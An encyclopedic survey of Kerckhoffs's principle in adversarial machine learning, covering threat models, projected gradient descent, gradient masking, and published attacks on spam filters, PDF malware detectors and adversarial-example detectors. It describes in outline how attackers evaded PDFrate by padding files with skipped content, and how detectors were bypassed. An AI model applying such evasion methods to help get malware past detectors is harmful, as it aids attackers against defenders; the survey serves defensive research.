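# Kerckhoffs's principle and defense-aware attackers in adversarial machine learning

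## Kerckhoffs's principle and what it asks of a machine-learning defense

Kerckhoffs's principle is the security engineering rule that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except a small, replaceable key is public. It comes from nineteenth-century cryptography, where the system was a method of enciphering messages and the key was a word or number that the correspondents had agreed on. Researchers later applied it to adversarial machine learning, the study of how people can deliberately make trained models fail and how developers can prevent this. There the system is a model, such as a spam filter or an image classifier, and any defenses its developers have added. A tester who follows the rule assumes that the attacker knows how those defenses work. Researchers in the field accepted this early, yet they have tested many published defenses only against attackers who did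 not know about the defense or did not use that knowledge.

### The rule and the reasons for it

In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a cipher that an army could use for years. The second, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not need secrecy and must cause no harm if it falls into enemy hands. The third is that correspondents must be able to remember the key without notes and change it whenever they like.

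Kerckhoffs used "secrecy" to mean the secrecy of tables, codebooks and machines, not of the key. He argued that these were hard to keep secret because many people held them. The French army of his day used a code dictionary, and every officer who carried a copy into battle might lose it there, so the enemy could gain the whole system at any engagement, even if no clerk committed treason. Commanders scattered across a campaign also could not agree on a new system whenever they wanted. The need for secrecy therefore more or less limited ciphers to commanders in chief. Kerckhoffs wanted the war ministry to accept only a method that it could teach openly in its military schools and that neighboring countries could copy if they liked.

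Kerckhoffs was less confident about changing keys than modern summaries suggest. He thought an army must be able to change its keys, but should not count on doing so in the middle of a long campaign. Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, argue that people who cite the principle often forget the clause about replacing the key. The clause matters because a secret that its owner cannot replace has the same weakness as the codebook, even if the owner calls it a key.

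Claude Shannon put the rule into mathematical form in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), which assumes that "the enemy knows the system being used". Under this assumption, the enemy knows every transformation the cipher can apply and the probability of each key, but not which key the sender drew. Shannon expected the objection that real codebreakers often do not know the system, and gave two answers. First, such ignorance can count as part of the key. If a codebreaker cannot tell which of three equally likely cipher types the sender used, that adds less than two bits to the key. Second, the assumption is "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", because a designer must expect the system to be discovered eventually.

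Software has strengthened the case for Kerckhoffs's principle, because anyone who holds a copy of a program can reverse-engineer it, working out the design from the code or the behavior. Replacing an exposed design may take months of building and testing, while a new key can be generated in a moment. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, draws the general lesson that every secret is a place where a system can break, so a designer should keep few secrets and make them easy to replace. The principle rules out security that depends on the design staying hidden, but it does not require anyone to publish the design.

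In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a set of guidelines for testing defenses, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) gave the fullest early statement of what Kerckhoffs's principle requires in machine learning. They hold that a defender cannot reasonably expect the defense algorithm to stay secret, even when attackers have no access to the model's internals. They allow a small secret if the defender can replace it easily and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system, though what such a key would be is less obvious for a classifier than for a cipher.

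### Adversarial examples and threat models

An image classifier $f$ takes an image $x$ and returns a label. If the correct label is $y$, an adversarial example is an altered image $x'$ such that

$$\|x' - x\| \le \epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad f(x') \ne y.$$

The number $\epsilon$ is the perturbation bound, and the double bars stand for some measure of distance. The most common measure, written $\ell_\infty$, is the largest change to any single value in the image. A usual bound for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color pictures of ten kinds of object, is $\epsilon = 8/255$. A color value of 100 on the scale from 0 to 255 may then end up anywhere from 92 to 108, and the picture still looks the same to people. Another measure, $\ell_2$, is the overall size of the change (the square root of the summed squares), so bounding it lets a few pixels change a lot.

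Without some bound the problem would be meaningless, since an attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog and the classifier would be right to change its label. But the bound only roughly represents what real attackers can do. An attacker trying to get malware past a detector needs the program to keep working and does not care how many bytes change. Carlini and colleagues accept this but defend the bound as a well-defined minimum, because a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

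The bound is part of a threat model, the stated assumptions about an attacker under which a defense is claimed to hold. A threat model covers the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. The goal may be any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). The capabilities include the perturbation bound and perhaps a limit on the number of queries. Kerckhoffs's principle governs the attacker's knowledge. Carlini and colleagues want all three stated because a claim of robustness without them is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. An attacker who exceeds the stated bound may learn something useful about the model but has not broken the defense, because the claim covers only attacks within the bound.

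### Projected gradient descent

Random trials are a poor way to find adversarial examples. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure. Attackers therefore search for failures deliberately, and most white-box tests of image classifiers use some version of projected gradient descent (PGD).

It starts from a loss function $L(x, y)$, a number that grows as the model does worse at giving image $x$ the label $y$. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to bring the loss down. The attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the pixels to push the loss up. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for every pixel, the direction that raises the loss and how steeply. With $B$ for the set of images within $\epsilon$ of the original, the attack under the $\ell_\infty$ bound runs as follows:

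1. Pick a random starting image $x_0$ in $B$.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image $x_i$.
3. Move every pixel by a small step $\alpha$, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.
4. Project the result back into $B$ by clipping any pixel that has gone too far.
5. Repeat from step 2, often a hundred times or more, and try other random starts.

In one line,

$$x_{i+1} = \mathrm{Proj}_B\big(x_i + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x_i} L(x_i, y))\big).$$

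Suppose the pixel that began at 100 has climbed to 107 and the step is 2. The next step takes it to 109, outside the bound, and the projection sets it back to 108. (The attack climbs, despite its name. It is gradient descent on the negative of the loss.)

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made projected gradient descent (PGD) the standard attack. The older fast gradient sign method takes a single step of size $\epsilon$, so it can miss worse examples that further steps would find. To see how much PGD might miss, they ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but acknowledged that the search could have missed isolated worse points and that nobody can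 be certain a given attack has found the worst example.

PGD also needs gradients that show it how to change the input. A defense can accidentally make them useless without removing the adversarial examples, which is called gradient masking. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, describe a simple case. Multiplying all of a classifier's internal scores by a large constant leaves every label the same but raises the model's confidence to nearly 100%. The gradient of the usual loss, cross-entropy, then rounds to zero in the computer's arithmetic, and the attack makes no progress. One CIFAR-10 model with this problem classified 81.30% of unaltered images correctly and 79.67% under an improved PGD with cross-entropy, which looks like near-perfect robustness. When the attack used a loss function that rescaling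 does not affect, accuracy was 41.16%.

### What attackers know and what they do with it

Some defenses place a detector $D$ in front of a classifier $F$. The detector rejects images that look tampered with, and $F$ labels the rest. An attack succeeds if an image within the bound gets past $D$ and $F$ mislabels it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, examined such defenses against attackers with different amounts of knowledge.

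An unaware attacker, which Carlini and Wagner call "zero-knowledge", does not know that $D$ exists. The attacker runs PGD on $F$ alone and submits the results, and $D$ may well catch them all. A white-box attacker has the weights of both $F$ and $D$ and looks for images that get past both. A black-box attacker can only submit images and see the output, which might be full probabilities or only a label or a rejection. Other attackers fall in between, such as one who knows about $D$ and its training procedure but does not have the trained detector. Many papers would call that attacker grey-box, though they use the term in conflicting senses.

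A white-box attacker knows everything about the defense except the random values it will draw. Suppose $D$ blurs each image by a random amount before inspecting it. Under the definition in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), the attacker knows the distribution of the blur but not the value that the system will draw for the next image. Shannon likewise assumed that the enemy knows the probability of every key but not which key is in use.

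Knowing a defense and exploiting that knowledge are separate things. An attacker might hold every weight of $D$ and still run ordinary PGD on $F$, ignoring the detector. That is a white-box attacker making a static attack, one reused without change whatever the defense. An adaptive attack is one that somebody designs after the defense is fully specified, using knowledge of how it works. Against the detector, a simple adaptive attack changes what PGD climbs. If $d(x')$ is the detector's suspicion score, the attacker can maximize

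$$L_F(x', y) - \lambda\, d(x'),$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much weight to give to staying unnoticed. The choice of this objective matters a good deal: Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, call an appropriate loss function the key component of any adaptive attack. Black-box attackers can adapt as well. One who has read a description of $D$ can use queries to hunt for images that pass it, without any gradients.

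If PGD on $F$ finds a misclassified version of each of 100 test images and $D$ rejects 97 of them, the unaware attacker's success rate is 3%. This rate covers only the altered images that PGD found. Other images within the same bounds might have fooled $F$ and passed $D$, but the unaware attacker had no reason to look for them.

### Why a test gives only an upper bound

Leave the detector out for a moment and take a plain classifier $f$ with $n$ test images. Its true robust accuracy is the share of images for which no permitted alteration produces a wrong label:

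$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \min_{x' \in B_j} \mathbf{1}[f(x') = y_j].$$

The bracket equals 1 when the label is right and 0 when it is wrong, so the minimum is 0 if even one $x'$ in $B_j$, the set of permitted versions of image $j$, gets the wrong label. Nobody can compute this minimum by checking every version. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 color values, and each can take up to 17 settings under the usual bound, so the number of permitted versions of one image can have 3,780 digits.

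A tester runs some attack $a$ instead, which proposes one altered image $a(x_j)$ for each original, and measures

$$R_a = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f(a(x_j)) = y_j].$$

Since $a(x_j)$ is in $B_j$, the minimum over $B_j$ cannot exceed the value at $a(x_j)$. This holds for every image, so it also holds for the average, and $R \le R_a$ for any attack that stays within the bound. A weak attack leaves $R_a$ far above $R$.

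The same reasoning shows how to combine several attacks. Suppose a classifier labels 100 unaltered images correctly. Attack A fools it on 40 of them, attack B fools it on 35, and 10 images are in both groups.

| Images | Attack A | Attack B | At least one attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–30 | wrong | right | wrong |
| 31–40 | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 41–65 | right | wrong | wrong |
| 66–100 | right | right | right |
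| Accuracy | 60% | 65% | 35% |

Reporting only the stronger attack's result would give a robust accuracy of 60%, and averaging the two results would give 62.5%. Both figures are too high, because a real attacker can try A and then B on each image and needs only one of them to work. Only 35 images survive both attacks, so true robust accuracy is at most 35%. If two attacks succeeded on opposite halves of the test set, robust accuracy would be 50% against each alone but zero against both. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask testers to take the worst result for each image before averaging across images.

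Croce and Hein built this into AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that counts an image as lost if any of them succeeds. On one CIFAR-10 defense with a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%, the four attacks separately left accuracies of 39.99%, 32.34%, 79.28% and 20.44%. Together they left 18.50%. The third attack had no effect, since the model's accuracy on unaltered images was also 79.28%. The most successful, Square Attack, uses random search and no gradients. AutoAttack is still a common test. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) applies it to 1,024 validation images for each model whose results it reports.

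Combining attacks usually gives only a modest gain over the best single attack. Across the 49 non-randomized models in Croce and Hein's main results, accuracy under the combined attacks is never more than about 2.2 points below accuracy under the best single attack. Relying on the wrong single attack overestimates robustness by far more. One model in the same results kept 89.48% accuracy under their improved PGD with cross-entropy loss, but 0.00% when they ran the same search with a different loss and targeted one wrong class after another.

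A tester who had only the cross-entropy attack could truthfully have written that no known attack did much damage to that model. Saying that no known attack works describes only the searches people have made so far, and the next attack can overturn it, whereas saying that no attack works is a claim about every permitted image. Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker has to find only one attack that works, while a defender has to show that none exists. Even well-tested models can turn out to be less robust than earlier measurements suggested. Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, ran automatically assembled combinations of attacks on 45 leading defenses from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, and for 29 of them measured lower robustness than the best evaluation then known.

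Only a proof can establish that no alteration within a given bound changes the label a model assigns to an image. Some models have such a proof for a certain share of the test images. This gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, while an attack gives an upper bound. For one classifier of handwritten digits, the proved lower bound was 93.32% and AutoAttack's upper bound was 93.96%. Such guarantees are hard to get for large models, and they cover only the images and the perturbation bound in the proof.

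For everything else, how much a high score means depends on how hard somebody tried to lower it, and a developer's own test can mislead. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) warns that accuracy under a chosen attack is a proxy for the true risk, and that models may come to do well on the proxy alone. A developer who revises a defense until PGD fails may have removed the adversarial examples or may only have hidden them from PGD. The unaware attacker had a 3% success rate against the detector $D$. A white-box attacker could submit the same 100 images, so robust accuracy against that attacker is at most 97% and could be zero.

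## 2004 to 2014: spam filters, malware detectors and the first scales of attacker knowledge

Spammers were adapting to filters well before researchers had a theory of it. They padded messages with innocent words and broke up suspicious words with stray punctuation. When filter designers caught up, the spammers changed tricks. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) modeled this in *Adversarial Classification* as a game in which each side computes its best response to the other.

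### A spammer and a filter that respond to each other

The filter in their game is naive Bayes, then the standard method for spam. It learns from past mail how much more often each word occurs in spam than in legitimate messages, and gives a message $x$ with features $x_i$ (the presence or absence of each word) the score

$$s(x) = \log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legitimate})} + \sum_i \log\frac{P(x_i \mid \text{spam})}{P(x_i \mid \text{legitimate})}.$$

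The filter blocks a message if its score exceeds a threshold. The spammer loses some utility with every change to a message and gains some if the message arrives. The best response is the set of changes that brings the score down to the threshold with the least loss, as long as that loss is smaller than the gain from delivery. In the simplest version, the spammer can only add words, up to 20 per message, and picks those most typical of legitimate mail.

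The filter's best response is to compute, for each incoming message, which original spam messages the spammer would have turned into exactly that message, and to add up their probabilities.

Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages. Plain naive Bayes missed 94 of the unaltered spam messages. When the spammer added words, it missed all 481, while the revised filter missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, the plain filter missed 408 and the revised filter missed 164.

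In the model, both players know almost everything about each other, including every probability the filter has learned. But the spammer believes that the filter is plain naive Bayes. In the terms used for later defenses, this spammer is an unaware attacker, and the 93 is little evidence of how the revised filter would do against a spammer who has heard of the revision.

Such a spammer could easily evade the revised filter by adding one more good word than needed. Suppose a message scores 5 above the threshold and each good word lowers the score by 2. The smallest disguise is three words, which puts the message 1 below the threshold. Deleting any one of them would push it back over, and this is true of every smallest disguise. A fourth word puts the message 3 below, so deleting any one word would no longer push it back over. By the paper's equations, this message can't be the smallest disguise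 of any spam message, so the revised filter falls back on the naive Bayes verdict and lets it through.

Dalvi and colleagues did not run that test. They let the game continue for many rounds, with the spammer learning a new model from the revised filter's verdicts each time, and the revised filter still performed much better than plain naive Bayes. But the spammer modeled the filter as naive Bayes in every round. They left finding the best response to the revised filter for future work.

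### Learning about a filter by sending it mail

Lowd and Meek thought the model gave the spammer too much knowledge (*Adversarial Learning*, 2005). Real spammers rarely know a filter's probabilities, but they can open an account that the filter protects, send messages to it and see which ones arrive. They also need only one message that gets through and still sells the product, so they don't have to reconstruct the filter.

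Their attack on word-based filters starts from a legitimate message that passes and treats each word that differs from the spam as a change to the spam. It reverses these changes one at a time, keeping each reversal that still gets through, and also tries to replace two changes with one. Each attempt takes one query. Lowd and Meek proved that when the filter is linear (it adds up a weight for each word, as naive Bayes does) and every change counts equally, the search ends with at most twice the minimum number of changes.

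They trained two linear filters, naive Bayes and a maximum entropy model, on 500,000 Hotmail messages that recipients had labeled. The filters used almost 290,000 features. The attacker knew none of the weights and worked mostly from a list of ordinary English words.

| Filter | Words the attacker tried | Median words changed | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 23,000 from a dictionary | 23 | 261,000 |
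| Naive Bayes | 1,000 most common | 34 | 25,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 23,000 from a dictionary | 10 | 119,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 most common | 12 | 10,000 |

Even in the worst run, the disguise took only 1.5 times the minimum number of word changes. These figures exclude runs in which the search could not start because no swap of words in the body changed the filter's classification. This happened in 16.3% of runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% against maximum entropy. Lowd and Meek expected a real spammer to overcome this by editing the subject line or starting from a different pair of messages.

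Hiding the weights therefore protects a filter poorly if anyone can query it without limit. Having to send tens of thousands of test messages is a real obstacle, but the algorithm was designed to be easy to analyze rather than to save queries. In a companion paper, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek showed on the same data that domain knowledge can considerably reduce the number of queries.

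### Five things an attacker may know

Dalvi's spammer knows all the weights, while Lowd and Meek's knows none, so their results are hard to compare. In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014) observed that earlier work had discussed the attacker's knowledge only loosely, application by application. They proposed that every evaluation state the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability, and they split knowledge into five components. A companion chapter, *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* by Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014), used these components to define two standard attackers for evasion, getting a malicious input past a trained classifier.

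| Component | Example in a spam filter | Perfect knowledge | Limited knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | the emails it learned from | no | no |
| Features | which words it looks for | yes | yes |
| Learning algorithm | naive Bayes | yes | yes |
| Trained parameters | the weight of each word | yes | no |
| Feedback | its verdicts on test emails | not needed | sometimes |

The perfect-knowledge attacker is effectively a white-box attacker, since someone who has the trained classifier gains little from also having its training data. The limited-knowledge attacker carries out what is now called a transfer attack, collecting similar data, training a surrogate classifier on it and attacking the surrogate in the hope that the result also works on the real system.

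A designer could also assume that the attacker does not know the features or the algorithm, and would probably measure better security. Biggio and colleagues warned that this security depends on secrets the designer may not be able to keep, and that relying on unjustified secrets can lead to catastrophic, unforeseen failures. They accepted secrets that had a good justification, but their default attacker knows at least the features and the learning algorithm.

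This is close to Kerckhoffs's principle, though they do not consider whether the remaining secrets are easy to replace. Trained weights make a poor key because retraining on similar mail produces a filter that behaves much like the old one. A surrogate trained on similar mail may behave much like both.

### The same detector under different levels of knowledge

In *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) tested how much the missing knowledge protects a classifier by comparing the two attackers on detectors of malicious PDF files. The detectors counted keywords that mark the objects in a file, such as embedded scripts or pages. Removing an object can corrupt the file, but adding one is easy, so the attackers could only raise the counts.

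The experiment used 500 malicious and 500 harmless files, half for training and half for testing. The perfect-knowledge attacker followed the gradient of the detector's score. The limited-knowledge attacker followed the gradient of a surrogate model trained on 100 files labeled by the real detector. With thresholds set to flag 0.5% of harmless files, the perfect-knowledge attacker almost always got past a linear support vector machine (SVM), a type of classifier, by adding 5 to 10 keywords. The limited-knowledge attacker did only slightly worse.

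Neural networks at first looked much more robust than SVMs, even against the attacker with perfect knowledge. The reason was that a network's score is almost flat far from the boundary between the two classes. The gradient there is close to zero, and for most malicious files the attack stopped after a few steps. Biggio and colleagues then changed what the attack minimized to

$$\hat g(x) - \lambda\,\hat p(x \mid \text{legitimate}),$$

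where $\hat g$ is the score of the detector or its surrogate and $\hat p$ is larger the more a file resembles known harmless ones. The second term gave the search a direction where the score had none, and evasion rose markedly. This was gradient masking in a model that nobody had tried to defend. It also qualifies a claim in the 2014 chapter, that assuming perfect knowledge gives a lower bound on a classifier's performance under attack. That holds only if the attacker also makes the best possible use of the knowledge.

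Šrndić and Laskov, two coauthors of the 2013 paper, then attacked a working system in *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (2014). Their target was PDFrate, an online service that scores a PDF file by the share of 1,000 decision trees that label it malicious. Its developers had described 135 of its 202 features, and Šrndić and Laskov found a way to change 68 of them. PDF readers skip any text placed between a file's index of objects and its closing section, but PDFrate scanned all the raw bytes, including that text, when it counted features. An attacker could therefore add fake fonts, pages and author names there without touching the malicious code.

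They took 100 malicious files, nearly all of which PDFrate scored at 100%, and prepared altered versions offline under four levels of knowledge. The attacker always knew the published features, and at some levels also had the roughly 10,000 training files, knew the classifier's type and settings, or both. An attacker without the training files used a substitute collection of the same size. One attack, mimicry, copied the features of harmless files to make 30 versions of each malicious file, and the attacker submitted the version that did best against a local classifier. The other was the 2013 gradient attack, run on an SVM surrogate because decision trees have no usable gradient. The table gives the more successful attack at each level.

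| Known besides the features | Attack | Median PDFrate score |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | gradient | 34% |
| classifier type | mimicry | 37% |
| training data | gradient | 29% |
| both | mimicry | 28% |

The least informed attacker achieved most of the drop, and full knowledge lowered the score by another six points. The attacker in the second row did worse than the one in the first despite knowing the classifier type, because Šrndić and Laskov ran only mimicry at that level. An attacker with that knowledge can ignore it and run the gradient attack from the first row, so the score at that level should be at most 34%.

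Having the true training data also let the attacker predict PDFrate's scores more reliably, which would matter to an attacker with only one attempt. With substitute data, the attacker's local copy of PDFrate gave the mimicry files a median score of about 18%, while the real service gave them 37%. With the true training data, the two medians were 29% and 28%.

PDFrate's developers had also considered an attacker who sets the six most informative features to random values typical of harmless files. They found that adding some malicious files altered in this way to the training set stopped the attack. Šrndić and Laskov rebuilt this defense and confirmed that it worked against that attack, but detection accuracy fell below 10% against mimicry. Training on mimicry files restored accuracy, so the method can stop an attack that the defender has correctly predicted, but a real attacker has no reason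 to use the predicted attack.

Šrndić and Laskov concluded that a detector built on hand-picked, easily computed features can be protected only by keeping enough knowledge about those features secret. This conflicts with the 2014 chapter's advice that designers should assume the attacker knows the features. The experiment gives the proposal weak support, because the attacks worked even though a third of PDFrate's features were secret. All four attackers knew the other two thirds, so the experiment did not measure the effect of hiding more. Features are also hard to replace once they leak. The paper's other suggestions, which do not depend on secrecy, are to use features closer to what makes a file malicious, classifiers that spread their reliance over many features, and combinations of several classifiers.

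### What research on deep learning took over

Much of the method carried over to deep learning, sometimes under new names. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) notes that evasion attacks are often called adversarial examples, especially when the target is a deep network for images. The 2013 attack was already a form of projected gradient descent. Researchers also continued to rank attackers by knowledge. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017) tested Android malware detectors in five scenarios ordered this way, and Carlini and Wagner sorted attackers similarly that year for detectors built on neural networks. Malware research later took the three-part threat model back from outside the field, when *Mate! Are You Really Aware?* (2021) adopted goals, capabilities and knowledge from the guidelines of Carlini and colleagues.

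Research on images mostly left out the attacker's practical constraints, such as having to keep the sales pitch or the malicious code intact, but malware researchers kept them. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025) cites one automated attack that got past commercial antivirus products 48.3% of the time.

The PDF experiments' warnings about flat gradients and about defenses that stop only the expected attack had less influence than they deserved.

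## 2017 to 2021: defenses tested against attackers who did not know about them

By 2017 several research groups had turned from making neural networks label adversarial examples correctly to detecting and rejecting them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from the first seven papers to propose them. Three were neural networks trained to recognize adversarial examples. Three used principal component analysis, which describes data by the directions in which it varies most. Two were statistical tests, and two relied on blurring the image or adding randomness to the network.

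### Three attackers for each detector

Besides the unaware attacker and the perfect-knowledge (white-box) attacker, the study includes a limited-knowledge attacker. This attacker knows the detector's design but must develop the attack on a copy trained on similar data, then transfer it to the real detector.

Carlini and Wagner tested detectors first against an unaware attacker, then against one with perfect knowledge, and last, if necessary, against one with limited knowledge. If the unaware attacker can evade a detector, the others can too. They reasoned that a detector that stops the perfect-knowledge attacker will also stop one who knows less, though the PDF experiments had shown that this holds only if the perfect-knowledge attacker uses that knowledge well. The limited-knowledge test is therefore worth running only on a detector that stops the unaware attacker but not the fully informed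 one.

They used an attack that they had published earlier. PGD looks for a misclassified image inside a fixed bound, whereas this attack looks for the nearest image to which the model gives a chosen wrong label $t$. It minimizes

$$\|x' - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \ell(x'), \qquad \ell(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big).$$

Here $Z(x')_i$ is the model's raw score for label $i$, before it turns the scores into probabilities. The loss $\ell$ is positive as long as some other label scores higher than $t$. With $\kappa = 0$, the attack stops raising $t$'s score relative to the others once $t$ is barely ahead. A larger $\kappa$ produces images that the model misclassifies more confidently. A search over values of $c$ balances staying close to the original against reaching $t$. Because nothing limits the distance, a competent attack of this kind should nearly always succeed,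 so a defense is measured by how much further it makes the attacker move the image.

### An eleventh label for adversarial digits

Kathrin Grosse and colleagues had trained a classifier to detect adversarial images itself. They made an adversarial version of every training image, gave all of these an eleventh label in addition to the usual ten for handwritten digits, and trained a new network on both sets of images. Carlini and Wagner rebuilt this defense for MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, and used their own attack to make the adversarial training images.

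The attacker, unaware of the defense, altered test images to fool the original ten-label network and submitted them to the new one. The new network assigned 98.5% of them the eleventh label. It classified half of the remaining 1.5% correctly, so the attacker got a wrong digit accepted less than 1% of the time.

The aware attacker ran the same program on the new network, using that network's gradients. The attack now also had to avoid the eleventh label, but an attack that makes the network read a 7 as a 3 does this automatically. It succeeded on every image. The average distance from the original rose from 2.05 on the undefended network to 2.26, or about 10%. If black is 0 and white is 1, a distance of 2.05 spread evenly over the 784 pixels changes each by about 0.073, and a distance of 2.26 by about 0.081.

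For the limited-knowledge attacker, Carlini and Wagner split the training images in half. The defender trained on one half, and the attacker trained a copy on the other half and attacked the copy. 98% of these attacks also worked on the defender's network, both when it was undefended and when it used Grosse's defense, at average distances of 5.1 and 5.3. With the weights hidden, the attacker had to move the images more than twice as far as in the perfect-knowledge test. But hiding the weights made the attack harder even without a detector, and the detector itself increased the distance by only 4%.

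### Merging a classifier and its detector

Zhitao Gong and colleagues left the classifier alone and trained a separate network to tell adversarial images from natural ones. It caught 98% of the unaware attacker's images. An aware attacker has to fool two networks at once, so Carlini and Wagner merged them into a single function with one score per digit and one extra:

$$G(x)_i = \begin{cases} Z_F(x)_i & \text{if } i \le N \\ \big(Z_D(x) + 1\big)\cdot \max_j Z_F(x)_j & \text{if } i = N+1 \end{cases}$$

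$Z_F$ holds the classifier's scores for the $N$ digits. $Z_D$ is the detector's score, which is positive when the detector classifies the image as adversarial. Suppose the classifier's highest score is 10, for the digit 3. If $Z_D = 0.2$, the extra label scores 12, so $G$ outputs the extra label. If $Z_D = -0.2$, the extra label scores 8, so $G$ outputs 3. So if $G$ labels an image as a 3, the classifier also labels it as a 3 and the detector accepts it.

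Carlini and Wagner then treated $G$ as an ordinary classifier and ran their usual attack on it. The attack succeeded every time, at an average distance of 2.31. It uses one constant $c$ to weigh distance against loss, and no single value of $c$ would suit the whole search if the loss changed by several orders of magnitude as the image moved. $G$ therefore multiplies by the classifier's top score, which keeps the extra label on the same scale as the digits.

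### Results for the other detectors

Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their developers had believed, even against the unaware attacker. Jan Hendrik Metzen and colleagues had built one that reads the classifier's inner layers. It caught 99% of adversarial examples from two older, weaker attacks, including the fast gradient sign method. When the unaware attacker used the stronger attack, it caught 81% and also rejected 28% of natural images. (Carlini and Wagner found this detector hard to train and reported the best version they could produce.) Much of the overestimate in these papers thus came from testing against weak attacks rather than from assuming that the attacker was unaware of the detector.

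Another detector worked because of a quirk in the test images. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel had found that adversarial MNIST digits have unusually large values in the last principal components. Carlini and Wagner reproduced this and traced it to the border pixels, which are almost always exactly zero in MNIST and which attacks tend to brighten slightly. An attacker who knows this can leave the border unchanged. On CIFAR-10, whose images have no such border, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between natural and adversarial images.

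Blurring each image before classifying it prevented 80% of the unaware attacker's images from being misclassified, but it did not increase the distance to the nearest adversarial example when the attacker knew about the blur. Averaging every 3-by-3 block of pixels is the same operation as adding a layer to the front of the network, so an attacker who knows about the blur can add that layer to the model and attack the result.

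The hardest detector to evade came from Reuben Feinman and colleagues. It runs the classifier repeatedly, using dropout to switch off a random selection of units each time, and rejects an image if the outputs vary too much. Carlini and Wagner first attacked it with a merged function like the one they used against Gong's detector, but Feinman's detector still caught 60% of the images. Its uncertainty score came from the network's probabilities rather than its raw scores, which upset the attack's balance between distance and loss. They then drew several random versions of the network and searched for an image that all of them would mislabel as $t$. This succeeded 98% of the time.

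On CIFAR-10, the successful attack needed changes about five times as large as on the undefended network, though people still could not see them. Carlini and Wagner considered this the only detector they had not completely broken. If they had stopped after the first tailored attack, they would have concluded that the detector caught 60% of an aware attacker's images.

| Detector | Images | Unaware attacks stopped | Distance with no defense | Distance for aware attacker |
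|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eleventh label | MNIST | 98.5% | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate network | MNIST | 98% | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Blurring | MNIST | 80% | 2.05 | no increase |
| Dropout | MNIST | 75% | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 81% | 0.169 | 0.227 |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that all ten detectors fail against an attacker who targets them. They described no tailored attack on two of the detectors, because an attacker unaware of those two had already beaten them. They judged that five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images. They recommended that anyone proposing a detector show that an attacker who knows about it cannot evade it, and also report how many natural images it rejects.

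### An attacker with the model but not the defense

Some researchers who proposed defenses after this study gave the attacker the classifier's weights but not the defense. The best-known case is Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*. Their defenses alter each image before classification in the hope of destroying the adversarial changes, so that a classifier $h$ and a transformation $g$ together return $h(g(x))$. They tried five transformations:

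- averaging the predictions for 30 random crops of the image
- reducing each color value to 3 bits, or eight levels
- JPEG compression
- total variation minimization, which picks pixels at random and reconstructs the simplest image consistent with them
- image quilting, which rebuilds the picture from small patches that resemble it, taken from a database of a million patches of clean images

Their "gray-box" attacker has the model's architecture and weights "but is unaware of the defense strategy". This is the same as the unaware attacker in the ten-detector study.

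The experiments used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Guo and colleagues used four standard methods to attack a network called ResNet-50, which labeled 76% of unaltered photographs correctly. They measured the size of a change relative to the image, so a size of 0.06 means that the $\ell_2$ norm of the change is 6% of the image's norm.

| Experiment | Attack images made for | System tested | Result |
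|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ordinary ResNet-50 | the same network with a transformation in front | 40–60% correct with cropping, 30–40% with total variation minimization or quilting |
| 2 | ordinary ResNet-50 | networks retrained on transformed images | quilting withstood 80–90% of attacks |
| 3 | ordinary ResNet-50 | combined transformations and other architectures | about 71% correct at best |
| 4 | the retrained networks | the retrained networks with their transformations | up to 50% correct |
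| 5 | each defended model | three of the transformations and a rival defense | 35–45% correct against one attack, 2% for the rival |

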